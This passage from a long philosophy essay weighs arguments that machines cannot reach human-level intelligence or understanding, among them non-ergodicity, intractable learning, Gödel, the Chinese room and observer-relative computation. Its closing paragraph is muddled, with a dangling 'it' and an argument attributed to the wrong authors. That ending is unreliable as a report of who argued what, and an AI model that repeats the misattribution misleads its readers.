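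Networks also deal with relevance differently from Dennett's robots. As a language model processes a text, it scores how much each earlier piece should influence its treatment of the current one. A text of 10,000 pieces requires about 50 million scores, and the model repeats the process many times, which is well within the power of modern chips. Nobody specifies which pieces matter, because the model learns how to score them in training. What it learned is spread across its adjustable numbers, so it doesn't have to search a store of separate beliefs. The result is a quick but fallible guess about relevance. Fodor's worry still applies in part, because the guess may be poor in a situation unlike anything in training.

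The Dreyfus brothers had a similar worry in 1988. Everyone agrees that a network should respond to new cases of a type as it learned to respond to old ones, but cases can be sorted into types in more than one way. The sequence 1, 2, 4 could reasonably continue with 8, if each number is double the last, or with 7, if the steps grow by one. People mostly agree on which continuations are reasonable, but a network might produce ones they would reject. Its designer can rule those out in advance, but the network then relies on the designer's common sense, which may not carry over to another context. The brothers suggested that a network might need the brain's size, structure and initial connections to generalize as people do, and perhaps also human needs, emotions and a humanlike body.

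The part about designers is weaker than it was, because human writing contains an enormous number of examples of what people find reasonable, so a designer no longer has to anticipate each context. It is less clear how much a body matters. Douglas Lenat, who spent decades entering common-sense facts into a computer, pointed to a woman whom the neurologist Oliver Sacks called Madeleine. She was blind, had cerebral palsy and couldn't use her hands, and had learned about the world largely from books that other people read to her. Dreyfus replied that she still had feelings and a body with an inside and an outside. She did, but her case suggests that a person can acquire common sense with much less bodily experience than most people have.

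### Landgrebe and Smith on missing models

A more recent version of the argument covers trained networks from the start. Landgrebe and Smith's *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) defends the thesis of their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022, second edition 2025), that human-level AI is mathematically impossible. They argue that computers run algorithms, which implement mathematical models, and that nobody will ever have an adequate model of human intelligence. They say this isn't a claim about speed or hardware.

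Landgrebe and Smith's reason is that a human being in a natural and social environment is a complex system. Such a system keeps evolving, exchanges energy with its surroundings, depends on context and has no fixed set of possible states. They think mathematics can model complex systems only partially and for limited purposes. They don't rule out that a computer could calculate a brain's behaviour from the right equations, parameters and starting conditions, but they claim that nobody can get these. This leaves it possible that human-level processing power is enough to run a human-level mind, but if they are right, nobody could use that power to do so.

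The formal part of the argument is about non-ergodic processes, in which the average over time along one history can differ from the average over all possible histories. Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The average of the two factors is

(1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05

so the average wealth of a large crowd of players grows by 5% a round. But a single player who keeps going will win about half the rounds and lose the other half, and a win and a loss together multiply her wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. Her typical growth factor per round is therefore

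√0.9 ≈ 0.949

which is a loss of about 5%. If everyone starts with $100, the expected average after 100 rounds is about $13,000, while the typical player has about 50 cents. Only about one player in seven is ahead. A few enormous winners hold up the average.

Landgrebe and Smith apply this to training. A developer measures a network's average error on known examples and uses it to estimate the error on future cases. The estimate is reliable if the future cases come from the same probability distribution as the examples. If people and their surroundings are non-ergodic, new cases that the examples didn't represent will keep arising, and even a very low error in training doesn't guarantee a low error on them.

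The gamble is an odd example here because it's easy to learn. Somebody who watched a few hundred rounds would know both factors and roughly how often each comes up, and could work out that players who stake everything usually end up poor. She could also find a better strategy, such as staking only a quarter of her money each round. A win would then multiply her wealth by 1.125 and a loss by 0.9, so she would typically gain about 0.6% a round. A non-ergodic process can therefore still have regularities that a learner can use. Landgrebe and Smith add that their example doesn't generalize to real complex systems, which they say lack such recurrent patterns. But their conclusion then depends on this lack of patterns, which non-ergodicity alone doesn't establish. Weather is complex by their standards, and forecasters predict it usefully several days ahead.

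A system can also generalize without a guarantee that what it learned will still apply. A doctor who moves to another country has no guarantee that what she learned will apply to her new patients, but most of it does, because human bodies are similar everywhere. Landgrebe and Smith say that human brains respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and they call this ability intelligence. "Without any preparation" is an exaggeration, since evolution and years of learning prepare everyone. But brains still have only finite experience of the same world a computer would face, and they respond adequately to it. Landgrebe and Smith are strict materialists, so they can't attribute this ability to anything non-physical. They need some other reason why a computer couldn't do what this physical system does.

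They would presumably answer that a brain doesn't need a model of itself to be intelligent, but a computer needs a model of the brain to match it. The argument then depends on what the model would have to do. A computer might need an impossibly accurate model of a person's brain and surroundings to predict what she will say next Tuesday. But like the emulated mathematician, it could match her abilities without having the same thoughts. A new employee can do a job without reproducing the previous employee's brain, and a chess program can beat Kasparov without predicting his moves.

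Landgrebe and Smith's answers to two theoretical objections are partly convincing. One objection relies on the universal approximation theorems, proved around 1990. For any continuous function on a closed and bounded range of inputs, and any margin of error above zero, some neural network stays within that margin over the whole range. If intelligent behaviour is such a function, some network can approximate it as closely as anyone likes. Landgrebe and Smith reply, correctly, that the theorems don't show that training will ever find this network. They also doubt that there is a fixed function to approximate, because people and situations keep changing. This second reply is less persuasive, because the input could include everything that has happened to a person so far. Her responses could then change throughout her life while the function stayed the same. Learning that function from a limited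 number of examples would still be difficult, so their first reply holds.

The other objection appeals to Deutsch's version of the physical Church-Turing thesis. Landgrebe and Smith answer that this is only a conjecture, and that applying it to a brain would require measuring the quantum state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles. They're right that nobody will make that measurement, but an emulation at the level of nerve cells wouldn't need it. They add that even an exact simulation of one brain would not give a predictive model of an open environment, because it would reproduce only a single history. But an intelligent person has no complete model of her environment either, and a simulation that reproduced her history would do what she does.

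Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, sort objections to conscious machines partly by strength, separating claims that something is strictly impossible from claims that it faces serious practical obstacles. Landgrebe and Smith claim an impossibility, but they mostly establish that certain models would be extremely hard to get. They also expect tests on fresh material to show that language models fail on "token sequences that are absent from their training material". Taken literally, this can't be right. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ sequences of twenty words, so most long sentences that people type are new, and language models answer them. The prediction is more serious if it means unfamiliar kinds of material, and only tests can settle whether models fail on those.

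### Uses that nobody can list

In *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, the complex-systems theorists Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) trace the difficulty of modelling human flexibility to affordances, the opportunities and obstacles that an environment offers to a creature with particular goals and abilities. A screwdriver is for turning screws, but it can also open a tin of paint, wedge a door or scrape putty off a window. An engine block can serve as the chassis of a tractor, a paperweight or a tool for cracking coconuts. The number of uses may not be infinite, but nobody can list them all in advance. Nor can anyone deduce one use from another, so a person could know everything about engine blocks as paperweights without knowing that their corners can crack coconuts.

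According to Roli and colleagues, an algorithm needs a fixed set of categories and can only recombine them. They compare its world to a box of Lego bricks, which fit together in a vast number of ways, all determined by their shapes. A child with scissors and sticky tape can ignore those shapes. They conclude that algorithms can't improvise, and that no ordinary computer will have general intelligence.

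Even if nobody can list all the uses of an object, it doesn't follow that human flexibility can't be modelled. Nobody can list all the positions in chess, but a program can find a good move in a position that is new to it. Roli and colleagues accept that a planning program could discover how to crack a coconut if it were given the facts that engine blocks have hard, sharp corners, that such corners break breakable things, and that coconuts are breakable. None of these facts mentions using an engine block as a nutcracker. Roli and colleagues protect their argument by counting anything a program can derive as already implicit in its categories. But a person also can't discover a use that her brain and senses give her no way to represent.

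A fixed stock of categories is less restrictive the more basic the categories are. A camera with a million pixels and 256 levels of brightness can produce 256¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ images, including pictures of every tool anyone will ever invent. The pixels are fixed in advance, but a network can learn new categories from them. In an early case that the Dreyfus brothers discussed in Daedalus, Geoffrey Hinton trained a network on family relationships without giving it the categories that people use for them. After training, a few of its units corresponded roughly to categories such as generation and nationality, though most had no clear meaning.

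Roli and colleagues extend their argument to robots. Suppose a robot wants to open coconuts and has only an engine block, which it uses as a paperweight. By moving around at random, it might bump into the block and register that it's hard and sharp, but they ask how it would know that this was the property to look for. This is the frame problem again, and it is a real difficulty for a robot that starts from nothing. Roboticists treat it as a problem of learning. *World Models and Predictive Coding for Cognitive and Developmental Robotics* (2023) describes affordances as something a robot must learn for itself, by building a model that predicts the results of its actions. A robot with a good enough model could try out the engine block in simulation before touching it. A robot that acts and observes the results also produces its own training data for practical skills, although Landgrebe and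 Smith claim that no relevant data of this kind could ever exist.

Roli and colleagues' deeper argument is that an algorithm can't want anything, so nothing is relevant to it. Organisms have goals of their own because they have to maintain and repair themselves to stay alive. In the podcast episode *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* (Brain Inspired, 2026), Jaeger still treated the ability to judge which problems are relevant as a fundamental difference between organisms and AI. He may be right that machines have no goals of their own in this sense. But once somebody gives a machine the goal of opening a coconut, some things help with that goal and others don't, whether or not the machine cares. To do what people can do, the machine has to find the things that help. It would have to care about them only if caring contributed something to performance that nothing else could.

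### A proof that learning is intractable

Descartes called his machine impossible for practical purposes. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, a group of cognitive scientists and computer scientists, claim to have proved something similar. They accept that human thought may be a form of computation, but argue that learning a human-like program from data is intractable, meaning that the time and other resources required grow far faster than the complexity of the situations involved.

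They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can collect as many examples as she likes of situations together with things that people might do in them, and the examples contain no errors. She may use any method of machine learning, including ones that nobody has invented yet. She only has to find a program, of no more than a given length, that picks a human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance:

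probability of human-like behaviour ≥ chance + *ε*(*n*)

Here *n* is the length of a situation's description. If 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours would be human-like, a behaviour picked at random has a 1% chance of being human-like. The margin *ε*(*n*) can shrink as descriptions get longer, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*. Dr. Ingenia doesn't have to succeed every time, as long as her probability of success isn't negligible.

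The proof connects her task to an artificial problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The input consists of bit strings, each labelled 0 or 1, with a guarantee that either some short, efficient program predicts every label correctly or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The problem is to determine which is true. In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved that this is intractable, given a standard assumption about which problems computers can solve quickly.

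Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast method. Anyone could feed it the labelled strings and test the program it produced on fresh ones. If the program beat chance, the perfect program must exist, because otherwise no short program could have done so well. If the method kept failing over many attempts, the perfect program almost certainly wouldn't exist. Her method would therefore quickly solve a problem that has no quick solution, so she can't have such a method. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind, and that existing systems are "decoys" which rigorous tests will expose.

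In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy points out that the proof does not establish its conclusion. Dr. Ingenia's examples are supposed to come from human behaviour, but the labelled strings can come from almost any source. A method could work well on human behaviour and be useless on the strings. The proof therefore rules out a method that learns everything, which computer scientists already knew to be impossible, but leaves open whether some method can learn how people behave.

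Guerzhoy shows the gap in this argument by applying it to the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, instead of to human behaviour. The same reasoning would "prove" that computers can't learn to classify the photographs, though they have done so since 2012. It would even "prove" that a computer can't learn to tell dark images from bright ones. Some sources really are unlearnable in practice, such as the output of a cryptographic hash function, a procedure that scrambles its input so thoroughly that examples don't help predict the next result. Turing's program for the Manchester computer was similar but less extreme. Human behaviour has much more structure than these sources. For example, people's chess moves obey the rules of chess, and their sentences mostly obey a grammar.

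A learner can exploit such structure if it has a suitable inductive bias, a built-in tendency to prefer some generalizations over others. The networks that succeeded on ImageNet had such a bias because their design suited natural images. Children must have suitable biases too, since they learn to behave like the people around them from far fewer examples than Dr. Ingenia could collect. Van Rooij and colleagues are willing to grant that the brain is a computer. If it is, and no method could learn human behaviour, it would be hard to explain how children learn it.

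Guerzhoy considers a possible repair to the proof, based on the fact that people can carry out algorithms, including scrambling ones. The reply is that people need pencil and paper for anything long, and that the learning problem may become much easier if the examples include their written steps. Leaving out those steps would make the problem hard but also rather artificial, like asking a machine to guess a message in a secret code without the key.

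The theorem's low standard for success raises another doubt. Language models predict the next word a person wrote far more often than chance, so at least this kind of human behaviour seems learnable at the lengths people have tried. Van Rooij and colleagues can answer that their theorem concerns how the computation needed grows, and permits success while situations are simple. But a proof about growth doesn't give the length at which learning takes too much computation, and that length may be greater than any that comes up in a finite human life. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that machines can learn human behaviour. To prove it either way, someone would first need a precise mathematical description of how people behave.

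## Two arguments that no program could be enough

Even if people can't learn a human-like program from examples, they might find one another way. Lucas, Penrose and Searle argue that no program would be enough, however they found it. Lucas and Penrose argue that people can do some mathematics that no program can do. Searle argues that a program could do everything people do and still understand nothing.

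### Gödel's theorem

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them, stated exactly enough that a computer can check every step of a proof. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed that no consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic can prove every truth of arithmetic.

Gödel gave every formula and every proof a number, which turned statements about proofs into statements about numbers. He could then construct an arithmetical sentence, usually called G, that is true exactly when the system has no proof of G. If the system did prove G, it could also prove that a proof of G exists, because checking a proof takes only arithmetic. That would amount to proving that G is false. A consistent system can't prove both, so it has no proof of G, and G is therefore true.

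The theorem also applies to any program that prints out theorems of arithmetic, because such a program works as a formal system. In *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961), Lucas used this against the idea that the mind is a machine. Suppose someone claims that a particular program has all of Lucas's mathematical abilities:

1. If the program is consistent and can do basic arithmetic, there is a sentence G that it can't prove.
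2. Lucas can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true.
3. So Lucas can do something that the program can't, and the claim was false.
4. He could do the same to any other program, so no program has all his abilities.

A programmer could add G to the program as a new axiom. But the enlarged program has an unprovable sentence of its own, and Lucas can see that this one is true as well.

Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). His 1994 version is about programs that never stop. A program that looks for an odd number that is the sum of two even numbers will search forever, and it's easy to see why. Suppose that all the methods mathematicians have for recognizing such cases add up to one program, A. Given a program's number, *q*, and an input, *n*, A stops only if it has established that program *q* will run forever on *n*. A may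 never reach a verdict, but it's never wrong. Writing C(*q*, *n*) for the run of program *q* on input *n*:

if A(*q*, *n*) stops, then C(*q*, *n*) never stops

A can also examine a program that is running on its own number, which means setting *q* equal to *n*. The run A(*n*, *n*) depends on only one number, so it must appear somewhere in the list of programs, say at number *k*:

A(*n*, *n*) = C(*k*, *n*)

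Now let *n* be *k*:

A(*k*, *k*) = C(*k*, *k*)

If A(*k*, *k*) stopped, then C(*k*, *k*) would never stop. But the two are the same run, so that run never stops. Anyone who has followed these steps knows that C(*k*, *k*) runs forever, but A will never establish this. So A didn't include all of the mathematicians' methods after all.

A faster computer wouldn't help, because A(*k*, *k*) gives no answer however long it runs. This is why Penrose rejects step 3 of the argument from processing power.

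### Which program, and is it consistent?

Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true if the program is consistent, and the program can normally prove that too. To do better than the program, Lucas has to know that it's consistent, a point Putnam had already made in 1960.

Mathematicians have good reasons to think that the usual axioms of arithmetic are consistent. But the program in dispute would have to cover everything a mathematician could ever accept. It might be as hard to understand as a trained network like GPT-3, and nobody could tell by inspecting it whether it was consistent. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf concluded in 1967 that the argument doesn't rule out that we are machines. At most, it shows that if we are, we can't know both which machine we are and that it is sound, meaning that it never proves anything false. Gödel himself allowed that a machine equivalent to human mathematical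 intuition might exist, and that people might even discover it, though they could never prove the equivalence.

Perhaps Lucas doesn't need to inspect the program, because he knows that his own reasoning is consistent and the program is supposed to match it. But two of the most careful logicians of their time unknowingly proposed inconsistent systems. Gottlob Frege spent years on axioms for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to tell him that they led to a contradiction. W. V. Quine published a new system in 1940, and within two years J. Barkley Rosser had found a contradiction in it.

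Lucas replied that such errors are more like malfunctions. An inconsistent formal system can prove anything, whereas people who discover a contradiction withdraw one of the claims that led to it. But a program can also withdraw claims. Turing had said in a 1947 lecture that a machine expected to be infallible can't also be intelligent, and that the theorems put no limit on the intelligence of a machine that makes mistakes. A program that guesses, checks and corrects itself may be right about G as often as Lucas is.

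C. H. Whiteley offered a comparison in 1962: "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, but everyone else can see that it's true. This limits what Lucas can assert, but it doesn't show that other people have a kind of insight he lacks.

In 1994 Penrose added an argument meant to avoid the problem of inspecting the program. A mathematician assumes for the sake of argument that she is program F. She is sure that her methods are sound, so she concludes that F is sound, and that F combined with the assumption that she is F is sound too. She can then see that the combined system's Gödel sentence is true, though the system can't prove it. But the system was supposed to include everything she could work out on that assumption, so she can't be F. Chalmers replied in 1995 that the contradiction comes from her certainty that her own methods are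 sound. He argued that anyone who has this certainty and can reason about their own beliefs ends up in a contradiction, whether or not they are a machine.

Even if Lucas were right, the ability that machines lacked would be very narrow. For a program the size of GPT-3, G would run to billions of symbols, and no mathematician could read it. (How machines do at ordinary mathematics is an empirical matter.)

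### Penrose's appeal to physics

If people can do mathematics that no program can do, and the brain is physical, then something in the brain must be impossible for any computer to simulate. Ordinary quantum mechanics doesn't provide this, because a computer can calculate the probabilities it predicts, given enough time, and any problem a quantum computer can solve, an ordinary one can eventually solve too. Penrose therefore looked for new physics in the step that quantum theory explains least, when a superposition (a combination of several possible states) gives way to a single result.

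He proposed that gravity causes this collapse. If the superposed states have their mass in different places, the superposition lasts for roughly

*τ* ≈ *ħ* / *E*

where *ħ* is Planck's constant divided by 2π and *E* is the gravitational energy associated with the difference between the states. A bigger difference brings a quicker collapse. Penrose also conjectured that no computation could determine which result comes out. With the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff he suggested that this happens in microtubules, protein tubes that form part of a cell's internal skeleton. For a superposition to last 25 milliseconds, long enough to matter to a nerve cell, *E* would have to be about 4 × 10⁻³³ joules.

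The physicist Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that superpositions in microtubules would break down after about 10⁻¹³ seconds, because the brain is warm and its molecules constantly collide. Hameroff and two colleagues disputed his assumptions and calculated times of up to 10⁻⁴ seconds. That is still 250 times too short, but they argued that the material around the microtubules might protect the superpositions for longer. In 2021 Sandro Donadi and colleagues reported that a detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy had found none of the radiation that the simplest theory of gravitational collapse predicts, but Penrose says that his version doesn't predict any.

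There is some evidence that microtubules matter to anaesthesia. In 2024 Sana Khan, Michael Wiest and colleagues reported that rats given a drug that binds to microtubules took about a minute longer to lose consciousness under an anaesthetic gas. But microtubules could affect consciousness without any quantum process, and even if one were involved, it could be computable. Penrose expects non-computable physics in the brain because of the argument from Gödel's theorem, so the physical proposal can't make up for the weaknesses in that argument.

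### The Chinese room

Searle wrote *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) in response to some researchers' claim that programs able to answer questions about short stories literally understood them. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned and storms out without paying. Asked whether he ate the hamburger, a program could answer that he didn't, although that isn't in the story.

Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines that he is locked in a room with a Chinese story, some questions in Chinese, and a rule book in English. The rules identify the characters by shape and tell him which ones to hand out in response to which others. They are so good that people outside can't tell his answers from a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word of the story. He has done what a computer does when it runs a program, so running a program isn't enough to make a computer understand anything.

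He later wrote the argument as a deduction from three axioms. The first is that programs are formal, meaning they specify how to handle symbols without reference to what the symbols mean. The second is that minds have contents, since thoughts are about things. The third is that handling symbols formally is not by itself enough for contents. He concluded that programs aren't enough for minds. The story of the room is supposed to persuade people of the third axiom.

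Searle's original paper also answered several objections. One was the systems reply, which holds that the man is only part of a system that includes the rule book and his notes, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorize the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, but he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply say that his brain might then support two minds, one that knows only English and another that knows only Chinese. This sounds far-fetched, but so does Searle's premise that a man could memorize the rule book. The man's sincere report in English that he doesn't understand Chinese would be no evidence about the other mind.

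The robot reply puts the program in control of a robot with a camera and limbs, so that its symbols are connected to things in the world. Searle answers that this concedes that handling symbols isn't enough, and that it doesn't help anyway, because the camera only sends the man more symbols. Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, defend this answer and mention a robot that Nasuto and colleagues built with living rat neurons as its controller. They write that it showed no sign of understanding or of acting for itself, so adding biological tissue to a machine isn't enough either. But a small culture of neurons that fails to understand anything is weak evidence about a program as capable as a person. And somebody who thinks that meaning depends on the right connections with the world can agree that handling symbols isn't enough, and still expect a computer with those connections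 to understand.

The brain-simulator reply bears most directly on the argument from processing power. It supposes a program that reproduces the pattern of neurons firing at the synapses in the brain of a Chinese speaker reading the story. If she understands the story, the program should too. Searle responds by giving the man a network of water pipes to operate instead of symbols. Each valve corresponds to a synapse, and when the man turns the valves according to the rules, the right answer comes out. Searle finds it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. He says the program has copied the formal structure of the brain's activity but not the brain's power to cause mental states.

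If he's right, even a perfect emulation wouldn't understand anything. But the pipes don't seem to help his case. A brain full of cells passing chemicals to one another doesn't look as if it understands Chinese either. People believe it does because they know what Chinese speakers can do and know from their own experience what understanding is like.

### The luminous room

The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland made this kind of objection in *Could a Machine Think?* (1990), with an example from physics. In 1864 James Clerk Maxwell suggested that light consists of electromagnetic waves. The Churchlands imagine a critic who argues that electricity and magnetism are forces, that the essential property of light is luminance, and that forces by themselves aren't enough for luminance. To support the last claim, the critic describes a man in a dark room waving a magnet up and down. By Maxwell's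 theory this produces electromagnetic waves, so the room should be bright, but it's pitch-black.

The magnet does produce waves, but the man moves it about 10¹⁵ times too slowly for anyone to see them. The critic's axiom seemed obvious but was false, and only research into light could show this. The Churchlands think that Searle's third axiom similarly assumes what he needs to prove. They say that nobody knows enough about understanding to establish the axiom by imagining a room, though they don't claim that it's false, and they agree with him that the room doesn't understand Chinese.

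Searle replied in the same issue of Scientific American that the analogy fails because electromagnetic waves have physical effects that explain the properties of light, whereas formal symbols have no physical effects of their own. But a running program is a physical process with physical effects, which is how it can steer a robot. Searle therefore needs a further argument that the physical process doesn't count as the program.

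### Is more computing power evidence of a mind?

In April 1999 Searle reviewed Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in The New York Review of Books. He assumed for the sake of argument that Kurzweil was right about what computers would be able to do, and adapted his Chinese room to chess. A man who can't play chess receives symbols that, unknown to him, represent positions on a board. He looks them up in a rule book and passes back other symbols. If the book is good enough, he will win his games without understanding chess. Searle concluded that Deep Blue didn't understand chess either, despite its speed. He wrote that more computer power by itself "moves us not one bit closer to creating a conscious machine".

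Kurzweil gave a version of the systems reply in The New York Review of Books the following month. He wrote that the man in the room is like a computer's central processor, and that the understanding is spread over the program and the billions of notes the man would have to make, just as Kurzweil understands English although none of his neurons do. He also thought Searle's story was close to a contradiction, because a competent questioner would soon expose a speaker who understood nothing. He wanted to build "functionally equivalent" re-creations of brain processes, which he distinguished from simulations.

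Searle thought "functionally equivalent" was ambiguous. A pocket calculator is equivalent to him, or better, at producing answers to sums, but it doesn't have the conscious thoughts he has while working them out. He added that once we know a computer works by shuffling symbols, its behaviour is no evidence that it's conscious.

Searle is right that processing power isn't evidence of understanding, since a computer can use any amount of it to choose the worst move in chess. His claim about behaviour is harder to accept, because behaviour is much of our evidence that other people understand things, though it helps that their brains resemble ours. Knowing that a machine works differently weakens this evidence but eliminates it only if symbol shuffling can't produce understanding, which is what he was trying to show.

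Moravec (1999), in *Letter re. John Searle's review of Ray Kurzweil, April 8, 1999*, estimated that a person working by hand would need perhaps 50,000 years to produce one second of intelligent conversation. His own estimate of the brain's processing power, 10¹⁴ instructions a second, implies a much longer time, over three million years at one instruction a second. He thought Searle was looking for understanding in the worker's head, when it would be in the changing pattern of symbols on a mountain of paper.

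Searle considers the speed irrelevant, because slow thinking would still be thinking. He may be right, but the speed affects how far we should trust our intuitions about the room, as it did with the magnet. People picture a man with a book, and nobody can picture three million years of paperwork well enough to say what the system would understand.

### What Searle can grant

Searle's argument sets no limit on what machines can do. In The New York Review of Books in 1990, he accepted that computers should in principle be able to outperform people at many activities, and compared this to steam shovels digging faster than people with shovels. In his 1999 review, he distinguished two senses of "intelligent". In the first sense, he is more intelligent than his dog because he has mental processes that the dog lacks. A chess program is more intelligent than Kasparov only in the second sense, that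 people can get better results with it, which Searle regards as a metaphor.

Searle's argument also isn't an objection to human-level intelligence in Chollet's sense, because a tester can measure how efficiently a system learns without knowing whether it understands anything. Searle accepts that a machine could understand, since he thinks brains are machines. He thinks an artificial machine made from other materials might understand too if it had the same causal powers as a brain, though its understanding would come from those powers rather than from its program.

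John Maynard Smith, the biologist Searle was writing to in 1990, asked what those powers could be. Searle had denied that consciousness depends on what a system's parts are made of or on how they are arranged and behave, so Maynard Smith wondered what was left. Searle reasonably answers that neurobiologists will have to find out, but until they do, nobody can tell which machines have the required powers.

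### Rocks, walls and programs

The Chinese room was supposed to show that the rules for handling symbols don't give them their meaning. In the same 1990 letter Searle made the more radical claim that physics alone doesn't even make anything a symbol. A mark or a voltage is a symbol only if somebody uses or could use it as one. Almost anything can be used this way, so molecules, solar systems and beer cans are all digital computers "in a trivial sense". He later wrote that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same structure as the program.

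Putnam, who by then had abandoned his own theory that the mind is an abstract computing machine, had given a proof of a similar claim in *Representation and Reality* (1988). Take a simple machine with two states, A and B, which alternate every minute: A, B, A, B, A, B, A. Now take a rock over the same seven minutes. Its molecules are always moving and its surroundings always affect it, so it's never in exactly the same physical state twice. Call its states in the seven minutes *s*₁ to *s*₇, and define:

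A = *s*₁ or *s*₃ or *s*₅ or *s*₇

B = *s*₂ or *s*₄ or *s*₆

Until the seven minutes are over, whenever the rock is in A, the laws of physics take it to B a minute later, and whenever it is in B, they take it to A. On a simple definition of running a program, the rock has run this one. With other definitions of A and B, it would have run a different program, and the same method works for any machine of this type.

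If the trick is legitimate, the argument from processing power fails. Every rock would already run the program for a human-level mind, so saying that a computer needs the right program would be meaningless. Functionalists would also have to accept that rocks have minds. Moravec was prepared to accept something like this. He wrote in his letter that the interpretations under which rocks have minds are too complicated for anyone to use, so those minds can never affect us. He added that an idea can be counterintuitive without being wrong.

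Most defenders of computation prefer Chalmers's answer, from papers of 1994 and 1996. A system runs a program only if it passes through the right sequence of states and would also have done the right thing with a different input or starting state. A calculator that shows 4 for 2 + 2 would have shown 5 for 2 + 3. Putnam's definitions cover only the states that the rock actually went through during the seven minutes.

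Chalmers noticed that this condition isn't quite enough, because a rock containing a clock and a dial could still meet it for any simple machine without inputs. So he also required that if a program's state has many parts, each part must correspond to a separate part of the physical system. To run a program with 100 on-off variables, a wall would need 100 separate parts that would affect one another in the right way from any of the program's 2¹⁰⁰ possible states. A wall has more than enough molecules, but there's no reason to think that any 100 pieces of it would interact that way.

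### The mechanistic account

Searle accepted that stricter definitions of computation might exclude walls, but he still thought that calling something a symbol requires a user. In *Physical Computation* (2015), Piccinini tries to define computation without one. On his mechanistic account, a physical system computes if it's a mechanism with the function of changing its internal states by a rule that depends only on differences between the states, not on what they are made of. A stomach has a function too, but its work depends on the chemistry of food, so it doesn't compute. Maynard Smith had made a similar point to Searle, that a computer can simulate digestion but nobody can use a digestive tract to simulate an aeroplane.

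Egan, in *Some Physical Systems (Literally) Compute*, says that in cognitive science a good mapping from physical states to a calculation picks out the causal organization behind some ability, such as detecting edges or grasping objects. Being in the state that stands for an input causes the system to enter the state that stands for the output. Putnam's definitions, by contrast, don't explain anything a rock can do. Curtis-Trudel (2024), in *Computation in Context*, argues instead that even if everything computes everything, particular claims about computation needn't be trivial, because they are relative to whichever way of regarding the system matters in the context. This may be enough for scientists, but it wouldn't satisfy Searle, because what a system computes would still depend on how somebody regards it.

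Bishop and Nasuto argue that the mechanistic account doesn't escape the problem either. They use an example from Spencer and colleagues (2013), an electronic gate with two inputs that puts out 5 volts only if both inputs are at 5 volts:

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | If 5 V means "true" | If 0 V means "true" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 V | 0 V | 0 V | false, false → false | true, true → true |
| 0 V | 5 V | 0 V | false, true → false | true, false → true |
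| 5 V | 0 V | 0 V | true, false → false | false, true → true |
| 5 V | 5 V | 5 V | true, true → true | false, false → false |

The gate computes "and" under one reading and "or" under the other. Nothing in the gate determines which reading is correct, and Bishop and Nasuto conclude that what it computes depends on an observer.

The example shows that we choose the labels, but both readings describe the same pattern of voltages, which doesn't depend on our choice. If the gate controls a robot's arm, the arm moves when both inputs are at 5 volts, whatever anyone calls them. That physical behavior is enough for an argument about performance. The most recent versions of the dispute are about consciousness instead.

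### The abstraction fallacy

Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, argues that computation can't produce experience because it presupposes somebody who already has it. Lerchner works at Google DeepMind but says the paper doesn't represent the company's views (PPC Land, *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious*, 2026).

According to Lerchner, a transistor's stable voltage is a physical fact, but somebody has to decide that a whole range of voltages will count as the symbol "1". He calls this decision alphabetization, and the person who makes it the mapmaker. A change from 2.0 to 2.1 volts is a real physical event, but it doesn't affect the computation because the mapmaker has assigned both voltages to the same symbol. In Lerchner's view, mapmakers form concepts such as "red" by finding what their experiences have in common. He concludes that no computation can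 create the first mapmaker, because every computation already needs a mapmaker with experiences. He compares a simulated brain to a graphics chip that simulates photosynthesis perfectly without producing any glucose.

Lerchner also uses this argument against Chalmers's thought experiment, in which chips replace nerve cells one at a time. He says a chip that copies only a cell's electrical firing leaves out the living metabolism that experience depends on. But Chalmers's chips have to copy everything that affects behaviour, which includes a good deal of chemistry. For Lerchner's objection to work, metabolism must matter to experience even where it doesn't affect what the person does, and his account of symbols doesn't show that.

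Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, reply that he has confused interpreting a computation with implementing one. An engineer decides that a high voltage means "1", but the device determines whether that voltage opens the next gate. They grant that the same sequence of voltages could represent a Beethoven symphony or a series of share prices, depending on the labels. But a working mechanism would also have responded in a definite way to any other voltages it might have received, and relabelling doesn't change those responses.

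They have two answers to it. The first is that "the right causal organization" is a type, which many different systems could share. Types are abstract, so a mapmaker still has to decide which systems belong to the type. But this argument also seems to apply to Bishop and Nasuto's own view. They think that consciousness depends on metabolism, the process by which a living thing continually rebuilds itself, and metabolism is a type too, shared by bacteria and elephants.

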